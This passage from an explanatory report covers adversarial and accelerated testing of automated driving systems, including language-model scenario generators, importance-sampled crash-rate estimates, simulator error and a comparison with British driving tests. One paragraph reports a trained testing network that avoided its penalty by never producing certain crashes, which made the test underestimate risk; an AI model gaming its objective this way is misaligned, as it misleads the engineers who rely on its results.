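Kulkarni and colleagues trained such an adversary in highway-env, a simple simulator that shows traffic from above. Their setup had two lanes, one background vehicle and no sensor errors. The trained adversary caused a collision in 97% of runs against a driver that combined IDM with the lane-changing rule MOBIL, and in 90% against a planner also trained with reinforcement learning. Any collision counted, including one in which the adversary rammed the other car from behind.

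Humeniuk and colleagues used the same simulator in 2026, also with two lanes and one adversary, but gave the main reward only for crashes that passed a set of validity rules. Once the adversary had learned to cause crashes, a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates so far, searched for new starting lanes, gaps and speeds from which to replay the adversary's commands while the ADS responded. The two stages together found 60% to 70% more valid crashes than the trained adversary alone. Software then sorted roughly 200 crashes for each system into about 12 patterns, which are far more useful to an engineer fixing faults than a list of individual crashes.

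### Scenarios proposed by language models

Gradients and reinforcement learning adjust behaviour within a situation that someone has already chosen, but a language model can supply the situation. *ChatScene* (2024) used one to write descriptions of situations, such as a car accelerating into a junction ahead of the vehicle under test and suddenly stopping.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes ScenGE, a system that combines this approach with gradients. ScenGE gives a language model 27 driving regulations, 100 questions from driving-licence tests and 14 common types of pre-crash situation. The model starts from a harmless description, such as a car driving round a corner, and invents a road user who creates a danger. It then writes code to run the scene in the simulator CARLA. ScenGE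 adds ten background vehicles and uses gradients to alter the paths of four so that they hem in the vehicle under test or block its view, for example by hiding a pedestrian.

The tests used three drivers trained by reinforcement learning, in 800 scenarios per method. On average, the drivers crashed in 82.0% of ScenGE's scenarios, compared with 50.0% for five older methods. The reported improvement of 31.96% is the difference between these two averages in percentage points. ChatScene, the best of the older methods, reached 75.1%, only 6.9 points below ScenGE.

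Altering six background vehicles caused fewer collisions than altering two, perhaps because the tested drivers became cautious in the confusion. Liu and colleagues also tried the scenarios on LMDrive, a driving system built on a model that processes images and language. Its driving score fell from 87.7 on harmless routes to 80.4, a much milder effect than one would expect from an 82% collision rate.

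Liu and colleagues then staged two of the scenarios with a real vehicle on a closed road, at reduced speed. The vehicle reacted too late to a pedestrian who stepped out from behind an obstacle in 11 of 15 runs, and failed to avoid a scooter during a left turn in 9 of 15. The researchers don't identify the vehicle, so its quality is unknown, but the experiment shows that a search in simulation can find a failure that also happens on a real road.

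*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn a user's request into a scenario for a modified highway-env, drawing on examples from recorded junctions. It then uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary inside that scenario. Splitting the work this way makes sense because a language model can generate a scenario in which a scooter appears during a left turn, but finding the speed at which the ADS fails to detect it in time requires simulation.

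### Can an adversary always force a crash?

An adversary with no restrictions can make almost any car crash, so a high crash rate against one shows very little about the ADS. For example, the adversary could drive alongside the vehicle under test, 1.5 metres away, then move sideways into it at 2 metres per second and hit it after 0.75 seconds. If the ADS starts braking after 0.1 seconds at 8 metres per second squared, its car drops back by only 1.7 metres before contact, less than half a car's length.

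This objection is strong against the 97% reported by Kulkarni and colleagues, who themselves suggest rewarding only crashes in which the ADS is clearly at fault. It is weaker against individual crashes. If a recording shows that the ADS had three seconds to brake and did nothing, the engineer has found a fault, even though the adversary was rewarded for causing the crash. Researchers have tried several ways to make more of the crashes informative.

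**Feasibility filters.** A filter can reject behaviour that leaves the ADS no way to avoid a crash. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds one into a token model, which generates traffic by picking from a vocabulary of short movements. Twice a second, the adversary takes the 20 movements, out of 3,969, with the highest probability under the model. It keeps those after which a neural network estimates that a crash is still avoidable, and picks the one that brings it closest to the vehicle under test. If none qualify, it picks the movement after which a crash is estimated to be closest to avoidable.

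Cui and colleagues tested SaFeR on 1,000 recorded scenes in the simulator Waymax. To measure how dangerous the scenarios were, they replayed the recorded path of the vehicle under test, which could not react, and it crashed in 76.1% of them. When a learned planner drove instead, it solved 86.5%. Without the filter, the replayed vehicle crashed in 82.7% of the scenarios and the planner solved 52.7%, so the filter removed many impossible tests while keeping most of the danger. ADV-BMT, an earlier method without such a filter, caused a crash in 91.5% of the replays, but the planner could solve only 32.4% of its scenarios.

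But a scenario that the planner solves reveals no failure. The other 13.5% could be due to faults in the planner, or they could be crashes that the filter should have rejected, and the solution rate doesn't separate the two. The filter counts a crash as avoidable if some sequence of actions would have prevented it, even though the ADS has to choose its actions before it knows what the adversary will do.

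The limit of 20 movements makes each choice plausible, but the whole path may still be implausible. If the adversary ten times in a row makes a choice that one driver in ten would make, only about one driver in ten billion would drive that way. AST avoids this problem by adding up the penalties over the whole run. Letting the adversary choose from 100 movements instead of 10 raised the share of scenes in which the replayed car crashed from 20% to 81%, but it also made the adversary's speeds differ far more from those of real drivers.

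**Adversaries that must drive safely.** Instead of asking whether the ADS could have escaped, engineers can ask whether the adversary broke any rules. Humeniuk and colleagues discard a crash if the adversary cut in or braked when it was too close, or sped up and hit the ADS from behind. Their minimum distance assumes that both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the ADS reacts in 0.2 seconds, and it adds a margin of 5 metres. For an ADS at 25 metres per second and an adversary at 20, it is

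(25² − 20²) / (2 × 5) + 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 32.5 metres

If the ADS crashes after a cut-in at 33 metres, the rules make it hard to blame the adversary. But under these rules the search also discards a crash after the 20-metre cut-in used in the earlier sections, even though the ADS could prevent it by braking at 0.6 metres per second squared if the other car holds its speed. An ADS could fail this easy test every time without the search reporting it. Real drivers cut in too closely every day, so a search limited to adversaries that follow the rules leaves out much of what the ADS has to handle.

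Corso and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using RSS to judge the ADS's own behaviour. The adversary can then misbehave, as long as the ADS also responds badly. Engineers could also use one of the reference drivers described earlier and keep only the crashes that driver would have avoided.

**Independently controlled background cars.** An adversary that controls several cars can coordinate them against the ADS. Suppose one driver in 1,000 would block the next lane at a given moment, and one in 1,000 would brake hard in front of the ADS. If the drivers act independently, the ADS faces both in one moment in a million, but one program controlling both cars can make this happen in every run. ScenGE coordinates its four altered vehicles this way.

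Engineers can prevent this by giving each background car its own driver model, which has a destination and is designed to avoid crashes. The search then varies only the starting positions and settings such as how cautious each driver is. Baidu's simulator, described earlier, has drivers of this kind. A crash among them is easier to believe, because none of the drivers was designed to cause it. However, such crashes are rarer, so they take longer to find, and some will come from faults in the simulated drivers, as in AutoWorld.

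Of the three approaches, keeping only the crashes that a competent driver could have avoided seems the most useful for finding faults, because it lets the adversary make the mistakes that real drivers make. This check works best after the search, when an engineer can replay the adversary's commands against a reference driver or a rival ADS. If that driver avoids the crash, the original ADS should have avoided it too. The comparison is fair only while the two drivers behave similarly, because the adversary's recorded commands stay the same whatever the driver does.

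### Why the percentages cannot be compared

The results in this field look like scores on one scale, but they measure different things:

| Study | What drove the vehicle under test | Simulator | Headline figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | IDM with MOBIL; a learned planner | highway-env | 97%; 90% | Runs with any collision |
| Liu and colleagues | Three reinforcement-learning drivers | CARLA | 31.96% | Percentage points above the average of five older methods |
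| Cui and colleagues | A recording; then a learned planner | Waymax | 76.1%; 86.5% | Crashes of a car that can't react; scenarios the planner solved |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | Two learned controllers | highway-env | 60% to 70% | Extra valid crashes, compared with a simpler search |
| Warner and colleagues | A commercial lorry planner | Object Sim | 94.6% | Runs with a collision, under altered sensor readings |

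Even when two studies both count collisions, a higher rate can come from a better search, a weaker ADS or a less restricted adversary. A fair comparison needs the same ADS, simulator, limits on behaviour and number of runs. Liu and colleagues held most of these constant when they compared ScenGE with older methods, so ScenGE's 6.9-point lead over ChatScene is more informative than any comparison between rows of the table. None of these figures is a crash rate for real roads, which engineers have to estimate by other methods.

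### Retraining on the failures

Once a search has found crashes, developers can train the ADS on them. Kulkarni and colleagues did this in cycles. They trained an adversary against the car, then froze the adversary and trained the car to avoid it. They then froze the car and trained the next adversary.

In the simplest version, each side trained only against its latest opponent. The first adversary made the original car crash in 86% of runs. Retraining reduced this to 40%, but the second adversary raised it to 87% by exploiting different weaknesses. The same thing happened in every cycle, with each new adversary causing crashes in at least 67% of runs. After five cycles, the car crashed in only 20% of runs against the newest adversary, but in 58% to 62% against the four earlier ones, because it had lost its ability to deal with them.

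Kulkarni and colleagues then kept all the old adversaries and picked one at random for each training run. The average crash rate fell from 64% to 38%. The 26% reduction given in the paper's summary is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 41%. When they picked the stronger adversaries more often, the crash rate did not fall overall, starting at 56% and ending at 58%.

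The 38% is an average over five adversaries, all of which the final car had trained against, so it shows that the car learned to handle known opponents better. To find out whether the car became safer in general, the developers would need to train a new adversary from scratch against the final car. *VCAT* (2024) provides a partial test by checking retrained cars against several attack methods.

Liu and colleagues trained a driver on ScenGE's scenarios from eight routes and tested it on two others. It crashed in 3.1% of the tests, compared with 4.3% for a driver trained on ChatScene's scenarios and 13.5% to 21.6% for drivers trained with the four older methods. Testing on new routes is better than testing on the training routes, but a new search against the retrained driver would be a harder test because it could be aimed at the driver's remaining weaknesses.

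The choice of adversary also affects how much a car can learn. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that retraining against adversaries rewarded for collisions helped little. Retraining against adversaries that tried to push the cars off the road helped more, and also reduced collisions. A car learns nothing from a crash it could not have avoided, so the feasibility filters should help with retraining too.

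*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) tested this. In one set of scenarios, cars trained on replayed traffic crashed in 18.7% of runs, those trained against unrestricted adversaries in 16.0%, and those trained only on solvable scenarios in 14.8%. The last two figures are too close to tell apart, given the variation between training runs, but cars trained on solvable scenarios needed 27% less training to reach the same standard. When the developers also chose scenarios by how much the car could learn from them, the crash rate fell to 11.8%.

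Retraining can also make a car too cautious. *CAT* (2023) reports that training on crude, rule-based attacks produced cars that completed less of their routes. Its own method, which generated attacks against the car's current behaviour and preserved more of the normal traffic, reduced crashes without this loss. After retraining, developers therefore need to repeat the ordinary driving tests as well as the search.

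## Estimating a crash rate from accelerated tests

Kulkarni and colleagues' adversary caused a crash in 97% of runs. This is not an estimate of the crash rate on real roads, because the researchers did not measure how often real drivers behave like the adversary. In an accelerated test, engineers also make dangerous behaviour more common than it is on real roads, but they record by how much and correct for it afterwards, usually with importance sampling.

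### Weighting each crash

Write x for everything the background vehicles do in one run. The naturalistic distribution p(x) gives the probability of x on real roads. A(x) is 1 if the vehicle under test crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate per run is the expected value of A when the traffic follows p:

μ = Σ A(x) p(x)

where the sum covers every possible x. In ordinary sampling, engineers draw n runs from p and divide the number of crashes by n.

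In an accelerated test, they draw the runs from a test distribution q(x), which makes dangerous behaviour more likely. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ A(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

The right-hand side is the expected value of A(x) × p(x)/q(x) when the traffic follows q. Engineers can therefore draw n runs from q, give each crash the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), and take the average:

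estimate of μ = (1/n) × Σ A(xᵢ) w(xᵢ)

Runs without a crash add nothing, whatever their weight. The method requires q(x) to be above zero for every behaviour that can happen on real roads and cause a crash. If it is, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions of the whole study would equal μ.

A run's weight is the product of the ratios at each step. Suppose a real driver would cut in at a given moment with probability 0.002, and then brake hard with probability 0.005. If the test raises these to 0.2 and 0.5, each ratio is 0.01. The run's weight is then 0.0001, so a crash in it counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

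### How many runs this saves

For a 95% interval of plus or minus 30%, the number of runs is

n = (1.96 / 0.3)² × V / μ²

where V is the variance of the result of a single run. In ordinary sampling V is almost equal to μ when crashes are rare. At a true rate of one crash per million runs, n is therefore about 43 million.

Now suppose that 1% of accelerated runs end in a crash and every crash has a weight of 0.0001. The rate is still one per million, but V falls from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻¹⁰, and about 4,200 runs are enough. Both studies would record just over 40 crashes, but the accelerated study would need only a ten-thousandth of the runs.

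Unequal weights reduce the saving. If one crash in 100 had a weight of 0.005 and the rest about 0.00005, the average weight would still be 0.0001, but the engineers would need about 108,000 runs. Half of the estimate would depend on a few high-weight crashes, and a study of 4,200 runs would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of them.

### A narrow interval around the wrong number

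The problem is worse when the test distribution almost never produces an important kind of crash. Suppose half of the true crash rate comes from close cut-ins, which the engineers have made common in the tests, and half comes from drivers behind who don't notice the vehicle under test slowing down. The engineers did not think of these drivers, so the crashes they cause still occur at their natural frequency of one in every two million runs.

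In 4,200 runs the engineers see about 42 cut-in crashes, each with a weight of 0.00005, and almost certainly no crashes from behind. They report 0.5 crashes per million runs, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.65, but the true rate is 1 per million. Ten times as many runs would shrink the interval to about plus or minus 10%, but it would most likely still be centered near 0.5.

The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all studies is correct, but the estimate from nearly every study is half the true risk. About one study in 500 would include a crash from behind, and that crash, with a weight of 1, would raise the estimate to about 240 per million runs.

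*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen without any warning in the data. In its example, a quantity follows a bell curve and failures lie in both tails. If the failures lie more than 4 standard deviations from the mean and engineers centre the test distribution on +4, half of the samples fail on that side, but fewer than one in a million billion fails on the other. As failures get rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error that engineers calculate from their samples still looks acceptable.

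Arief and colleagues propose training a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, even if it also includes some safe scenarios. Engineers then find the most likely failure in each part of that region and sample around each one. This gives an upper bound on the crash rate, and a poor network makes that bound too high rather than too low. But the guarantee assumes that if one scenario causes a failure, any scenario that is more extreme in every respect does too. A car that copes when another vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead but fails at 15 metres, like the inconsistent systems described earlier, breaks that assumption.

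*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that a study doesn't always need to cover every failure region, because a region that is far less likely than the others adds little to the total crash rate. Engineers still need some evidence of how unlikely the crashes are in the regions they leave out.

### Altering a few vehicles at critical moments

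In real traffic, many vehicles each make many choices, and altering every choice makes the weights too noisy to be useful. Suppose each altered choice multiplies the weight by either 0.8 or 1.2, at random. Over 100 choices, this noise multiplies the number of runs needed by about 50. Over 800 choices, such as eight cars for 100 steps, the factor is about 40 trillion.

Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoid this by letting nearly all the background vehicles drive naturally nearly all the time. In their naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), the program does the following at each step:

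1. It looks up the natural probability of every manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle, using recorded driving.
2. It estimates the chance that each manoeuvre leads to a crash. The ADS is a black box to the testers, so the program uses a simple stand-in for it, which researchers call a surrogate model.
3. It multiplies the two numbers to get the manoeuvre's criticality.
4. It selects the vehicle with the highest total criticality and alters only that vehicle's probabilities. If every total is zero, it alters nothing.

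The selected vehicle's new probabilities are

q = εp + (1 − ε) × criticality / total criticality

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.5 and invented values for three manoeuvres, the calculation looks like this:

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | Test probability | Ratio p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.4945 | 2 |
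| Cuts in with a long gap | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| Cuts in with a short gap | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.417 | 0.0024 |

The dangerous cut-in becomes about 400 times as common. The εp term keeps every natural manoeuvre possible and caps every ratio at 1/ε, which is 2 here. It protects only partly against an inaccurate stand-in. If the stand-in wrongly rates a manoeuvre as harmless, the selected vehicle makes it half as often as a real driver would, so the engineers are less likely to see the resulting crash than in ordinary sampling.

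Feng and colleagues tested two simulated cars in 400-metre runs on a motorway. The program altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near each car. To estimate the first car's crash rate with an interval of plus or minus 30%, they needed 87,400 accelerated runs instead of 43.9 million in simulated natural traffic, about 500 times fewer. The second car needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, about 6,000 times fewer. It crashed in 4.6% of the accelerated runs, but after weighting, its rate for each of five crash types agreed with the rate in simulated natural traffic.

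The reduction in the number of runs is uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test of the second car ten times for each of three values of ε, the average number of runs ranged from 2,270 to 9,400.

### Dense reinforcement learning

NADE uses a fixed formula to set how aggressive the selected vehicle should be. A follow-up paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023), replaces the formula with a trained neural network. At each moment the network sets the probability that the most critical vehicle will carry out its dangerous manoeuvre.

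Most moments in traffic have no effect on whether a crash follows, so a network that trains on all of them learns very little. Dense reinforcement learning removes these moments from the training record and joins the rest together. In one example, a car cut in and forced the vehicle under test to brake. Another car changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused a crash. The 28 steps in between had no effect, so the edited record goes straight from the cut-in to the lane change.

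Feng and colleagues first tried this on a simpler task, in which the network only had to cause crashes. When they removed 99.3% of the time steps, the network learned to raise the crash rate, whereas a network trained on the full record did not. They also proved that removing the uncritical steps makes learning less noisy without changing its expected direction.

The score for the accelerated test penalises crashes with larger weights more heavily. A large weight means that the test produces the crash too rarely, so the penalty should train the network to produce it more often. But the network can also avoid the penalty by never producing the crash. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on runs it had generated itself, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They solved this by generating the training runs with a fixed rule, under which the selected vehicle made its dangerous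 manoeuvre 1% of the time.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, the vehicle under test crashed in 0.32% of accelerated runs, about 20,000 times its rate in simulated natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed, as did the crash types, impact speeds and near misses. Estimating the crash rate took 91,000 accelerated runs on average, compared with 190 million runs in natural traffic. About 9,000 accelerated runs would have been enough if all the crashes had carried the same weight, so the unequal weights increased the number of runs about tenfold. Acceleration reduced the testing needed by a factor of between about 900 and 2,400 across various motorways, trip lengths and a busy German roundabout.

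### The track tests

Feng and colleagues then used a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source ADS Autoware. It drove on a 4-kilometre motorway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Ypsilanti, Michigan, and on the urban streets of Mcity. The traffic around it was simulated, as in the augmented-reality tests described earlier, and the car's sensors did not have to detect it.

The interval narrowed to plus or minus 30% after 156 runs on the motorway track and 117 on the urban one. The researchers estimated that ordinary testing, which they did not carry out, would need 25 million and 21 million runs, making the accelerated tests more than 100,000 times faster. At one lap per run, 25 million runs of the motorway loop would cover 100 million kilometres.

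The larger saving on the tracks came from simplifying the traffic. With the traffic model from the simulations, even the accelerated test would have taken about 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so the researchers replaced it with randomised versions of the IDM and MOBIL driving rules described earlier. The track tests therefore show that the method works with a real car, but they don't estimate how often that car would crash on Michigan's roads. The lower end of the reported range of 1,000 to 100,000 times comes from the realistic simulations, and the upper end comes from the simplified track traffic. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a thousandfold cut in time and cost and a 99.99% reduction in test miles, a factor of 10,000.

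### Adapting the test to the car

Accelerated tests save the most testing when the stand-in crashes in the same situations as the ADS. Developers rarely have a stand-in that good, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the stand-in using the test results.

One way to choose the test distribution is to learn it during the test. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) did this in a small grid game in which the tested program failed about four times in 1,000. The method needed 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for ordinary sampling. Failures in that game were thousands of times more common than crashes in the motorway simulations, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in those simulations.

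Engineers can also correct the estimate after the test. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) does this with control variates, which are quantities that vary with the result and have known averages. If a control variate's average in the sample is too high by chance, the crash estimate is probably off too, and engineers can correct it. The paper builds its control variates from several stand-ins and considers only the critical moments. In simulated overtaking, this method needed roughly a tenth as many runs as NADE.

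Neither correction helps much if the test never produced the important crashes. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*. They tested a car with NADE, using a stand-in that drove more cautiously than the car. The stand-in avoided some crashes the car would have had, so NADE rarely staged them, and the estimate did not reach the true rate.

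Yang and colleagues then combined three stand-ins, one normal, one aggressive and one cautious. With equal shares, the estimates for all three test cars agreed with those from natural traffic, but the number of runs fell by a factor of only 27 to 36. Adjusting the shares to suit each car cut the runs by a further 22% to 38%, bringing the factor to between 43 and 46. Factors in the thousands have been reported for a single stand-in, but a smaller reduction is worth accepting to avoid missing crashes. The experiment was a fairly easy test of the method, because one of the three cars was identical to one of the stand-ins.

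### When to stop testing, and what risk remains

Feng and colleagues stop testing when the confidence interval narrows to plus or minus 30%. When weights vary, a rare crash with a large weight raises the estimate and widens the interval, so a study that happens not to sample one will stop sooner and report a lower rate. Fixing the number of runs in advance would avoid this.

Many scenario-based tests don't produce an interval at all. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that testers may stop once they have covered a planned set of conditions, but that full coverage doesn't tell them how often the car will fail. It also depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether to divide the gap in a cut-in into ten values or a hundred. Zhao and colleagues argue that testers should decide when to stop by the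 residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after testing. They measure it as the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from the ODD:

θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ

Here θᵢ is the chance of failure in one type of scenario, and Opᵢ is the share of real driving scenarios of that type. Suppose a car fails in one out of 1,000 cut-ins and in one out of ten encounters with a vehicle driving the wrong way. If cut-ins are 2% of scenarios and wrong-way vehicles are one in a million, cut-ins contribute 20 failures per million scenarios and wrong-way vehicles contribute 0.1. Fixing only the wrong-way fault would remove 0.5% of the risk.

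Software engineers have faced this problem too. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding many such faults may therefore improve safety very little.

Targeted testing can be worse than random testing at finding the faults that matter. Suppose there are 100 types of scenario, a fault causes failures in 1% of the scenarios of one type, and engineers have time for 10,000 tests. If they target every type equally, with 100 tests each, they have a 63% chance of finding the fault. If they instead draw scenarios at random from real driving, their chance is about 10% when the faulty type makes up 0.1% of driving, but over 99.9% when it makes up 10%. Targeted tests are therefore better than random ones at finding faults in rare situations, but worse at finding faults in common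 situations.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent assessor first test the car on a set of scenarios modelled on a driving-licence test, at several levels of risk, and then have it drive in NADE to estimate its crash rate. The paper cites a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, which is a good reason not to test only the extremes.

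### Errors that more runs do not reduce

Everything so far concerns the crash rate in simulated traffic. When Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, they mean that the estimates agree on average with their own simulation of natural traffic. The difference between a simulated estimate and the true rate on the road has two parts:

total error = (estimate − simulator's true rate) + (simulator's true rate − road's true rate)

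More runs reduce the first part, which is statistical error. They have no effect on the second, which comes from the simulator.

Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. A car has near misses in 17 of 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 in simulation (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by no more than 2 percentage points, but reach only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. The engineers then improve the simulator, which now gives a rate of 2.9% and meets the 95% requirement. They run 50,000 scenarios in it and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%.

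That last interval covers only the statistical error in the simulator. The engineers accepted a simulator that might be wrong by 2 percentage points, and the 500 road scenarios alone are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%. A regulator who saw only the final interval would think the engineers knew the rate far more precisely than they do.

The check is also much weaker for crashes. At one crash per million runs, 500 road scenarios would almost certainly include none, so a simulator that never produced a crash would match their crash count. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that engineers also need evidence about how good the simulator's physical models are and how well it was developed.

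In an accelerated test, an error in the traffic model makes the weights wrong. In the earlier example, real drivers braked hard after cutting in with probability 0.005. If the true figure is 0.01, every crash of that kind should count twice as much. Engineers also know these probabilities least well, because the behaviour is rare. The 2021 study by Feng and colleagues used about 14,000 recorded lane changes, all on motorways in dry daylight. A manoeuvre that drivers make once in 100,000 lane changes would probably be missing from those recordings. Its natural probability in the model would then be zero, so no vehicle would make it in the test, and no weight could correct for its absence.

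Engineers can adjust the traffic model until simulated human drivers crash as often as real ones. This corrects the overall crash rate, but the model may still produce, for example, too many rear-end crashes and too few cut-in crashes. An ADS that is good at avoiding rear-end crashes would then look safer than it is.

Another option is to run the same scenarios on the road and in the simulator, and use the difference to correct a larger set of simulated runs. *Sim2Val* (2025) used this method to estimate how close a car came to other objects at junctions. With 138 paired runs and 781 simulated ones, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 road runs alone. *X4Val* (2026) extends the method with learned predictors, and one of its case studies estimates a planner's error in Germany after limited testing there. Both methods correct for simulator error and reduce the number of road runs needed,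 but they depend on every run yielding a measurement of distance or error, whereas a few hundred road runs would yield no crashes to compare.

For crashes, engineers can at least check how much the estimated rate depends on the traffic model. They have already recorded the weights, so they can double the assumed frequency of hard braking after a cut-in and recalculate the crash rate without running new tests. If the rate rises from 1 to 1.9 per million, the traffic model is a larger source of uncertainty than a statistical interval of plus or minus 30%, and they would learn more from recording more cut-ins on real roads than from another million simulated runs.

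## Testing a human driver and testing an automated one

Even an accelerated test takes thousands of runs to estimate the crash rate of an ADS, while a learner in Britain can earn a full licence with one drive of about 40 minutes. The examiner can decide so quickly because they already know a lot about any human candidate, and much of that knowledge doesn't apply to an ADS.

### What a British driving test samples

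Driving test candidates read a number plate from 20 metres away and answer two questions about vehicle safety, according to the government's *What happens during the test*. On the road they stop and move off several times, park or reverse once, and spend about 20 minutes following a satnav or traffic signs. The route never includes a motorway, and candidates can't look it up beforehand. They pass if they make no dangerous or serious faults and no more than 15 minor ones, as *Driving test faults and your result* explains. A serious fault only has to be potentially dangerous, so a candidate who pulls out of a junction without looking can fail even if the road is empty, whereas most tests of an ADS count collisions.

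In a driving test, dangerous traffic appears only by chance. *Car driving test*, the official guidance for examiners, lists overtaking and level crossings among the things a candidate does if the opportunity arises. The closest the test comes to staging a danger is the emergency stop, in which the candidate brakes hard at the examiner's signal. According to Despatch's *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025), examiners have included it in one test in seven since November 2025, down from one in three, as part of changes that allow more driving on fast roads. An examiner writing in Safe Driving for Life's *Your driving test and the emergency stop* describes postponing the exercise when traffic is in the way, so it normally involves no other vehicle. Some candidates drive abnormally slowly while waiting for the signal, and the examiner has to ask them to drive normally. Learners also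 take a theory test with film clips of developing hazards, but they respond only by clicking a button when they spot one.

At the rate given earlier, one reported crash per 20,000 hours, an average driver would crash in about one 40-minute test out of 30,000. A driver ten times as dangerous would still crash in only about one out of 3,000. The examiner therefore looks for bad habits. Ready to Pass' *Driving test marking, faults and results* lists poor observation at junctions first among the reasons for failing.

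Passing a short test is weak evidence that even a human will drive safely. The National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* (2025) finds that current American licensing exams do not strongly predict driving safety.

### What the examiner takes for granted

If a candidate looks properly at six junctions, the examiner assumes that they will look at the seventh. The examiner also assumes that the candidate would slow down for a loose horse, though there was no horse on the route. These assumptions rely on things that the test barely checks. The candidate must be able to recognise a horse, guess what it might do, and apply what they know to a new situation. They must also want to avoid being hurt, and know that a court can punish them for dangerous driving.

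In *Should We Require Licensing Tests and Graduated Licensing for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Sivak and Schoettle (2015) noted that American licensing tests check how sharply a person sees but not whether they recognise what they see, presumably because all humans do this well. They gave a fallen power line and a flooded road as examples of scenes that a computer might fail to recognise. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A test of recognition alone would have missed this fault, because the car detected the water.

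Police sometimes hold back freeway traffic by driving slowly in front of it. Most drivers would understand the aim and stay behind, even if they had never seen this before. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that a Waymo car tried to get past. One video of this doesn't show how often it happens, but Waymo's cars had also repeatedly driven into freeway work zones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways on 11 November 2026.

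Many places let new drivers gain experience in easy conditions before they drive alone at night. Sivak and Schoettle argue that this makes no sense for an ADS, because daytime practice won't help a car whose sensors don't work in the dark. Their argument is too strong for software that learns, since a network trained in daylight may learn things about other drivers that also hold at night. But testers can't assume that what it learns will carry over, and Li and colleagues found that a car that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one.

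Fear of injury gives a person a strong reason to avoid a crash, whatever their instructor taught them. An ADS is only as cautious as its developers make it. But an ADS doesn't drive drunk or look at a phone, as people do despite the danger.

**Responsibility.** In a British driving test, the examiner does not supervise the candidate, and intervenes only for safety. Once qualified, the driver can lose their licence or go to prison for dangerous driving. Regulators can punish the company behind an ADS, which gives the company a reason to make the car safer, but the car drives no differently until engineers change it.

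Aviation also assesses the vehicle and the person in charge of it differently. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that naval officials use engineering methods to assess an aircraft, whereas a commanding officer who qualifies a pilot largely trusts the pilot's decisions when something goes wrong. An ADS also does the driver's job, so its engineering assessment has to cover the decisions a driver would make in those situations.

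### What testers can do only with a machine

Testers can give an ADS the same cut-in a thousand times without tiring it, or run a thousand copies at once. They can send a child-sized dummy into its path, or make a simulated lorry run a red light at full speed. A person could face the same lorry in a driving simulator, but would know that it wasn't real. With access to the software, engineers can also check what the ADS detected and what it predicted other vehicles would do, whereas a human driver can only give an account from memory.

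A result from one automated vehicle can also apply to a whole fleet, whereas we can infer little about other drivers when one person drives into a flood. Waymo's recall covered all 3,791 of its vehicles with the affected system because they shared the fault. The company applied an interim fix to all of them on the day of the incident.

That speed complicates licensing. Waymo's fix changed the cars' maps and the weather conditions in which they may operate, so a test result from the day before applied to a slightly different system. Sensors also differ between generations of car. A licence for an ADS would have to specify the software, hardware, maps and ODD, and the regulator would need a rule for which changes require a new test.

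### The two-part Michigan assessment

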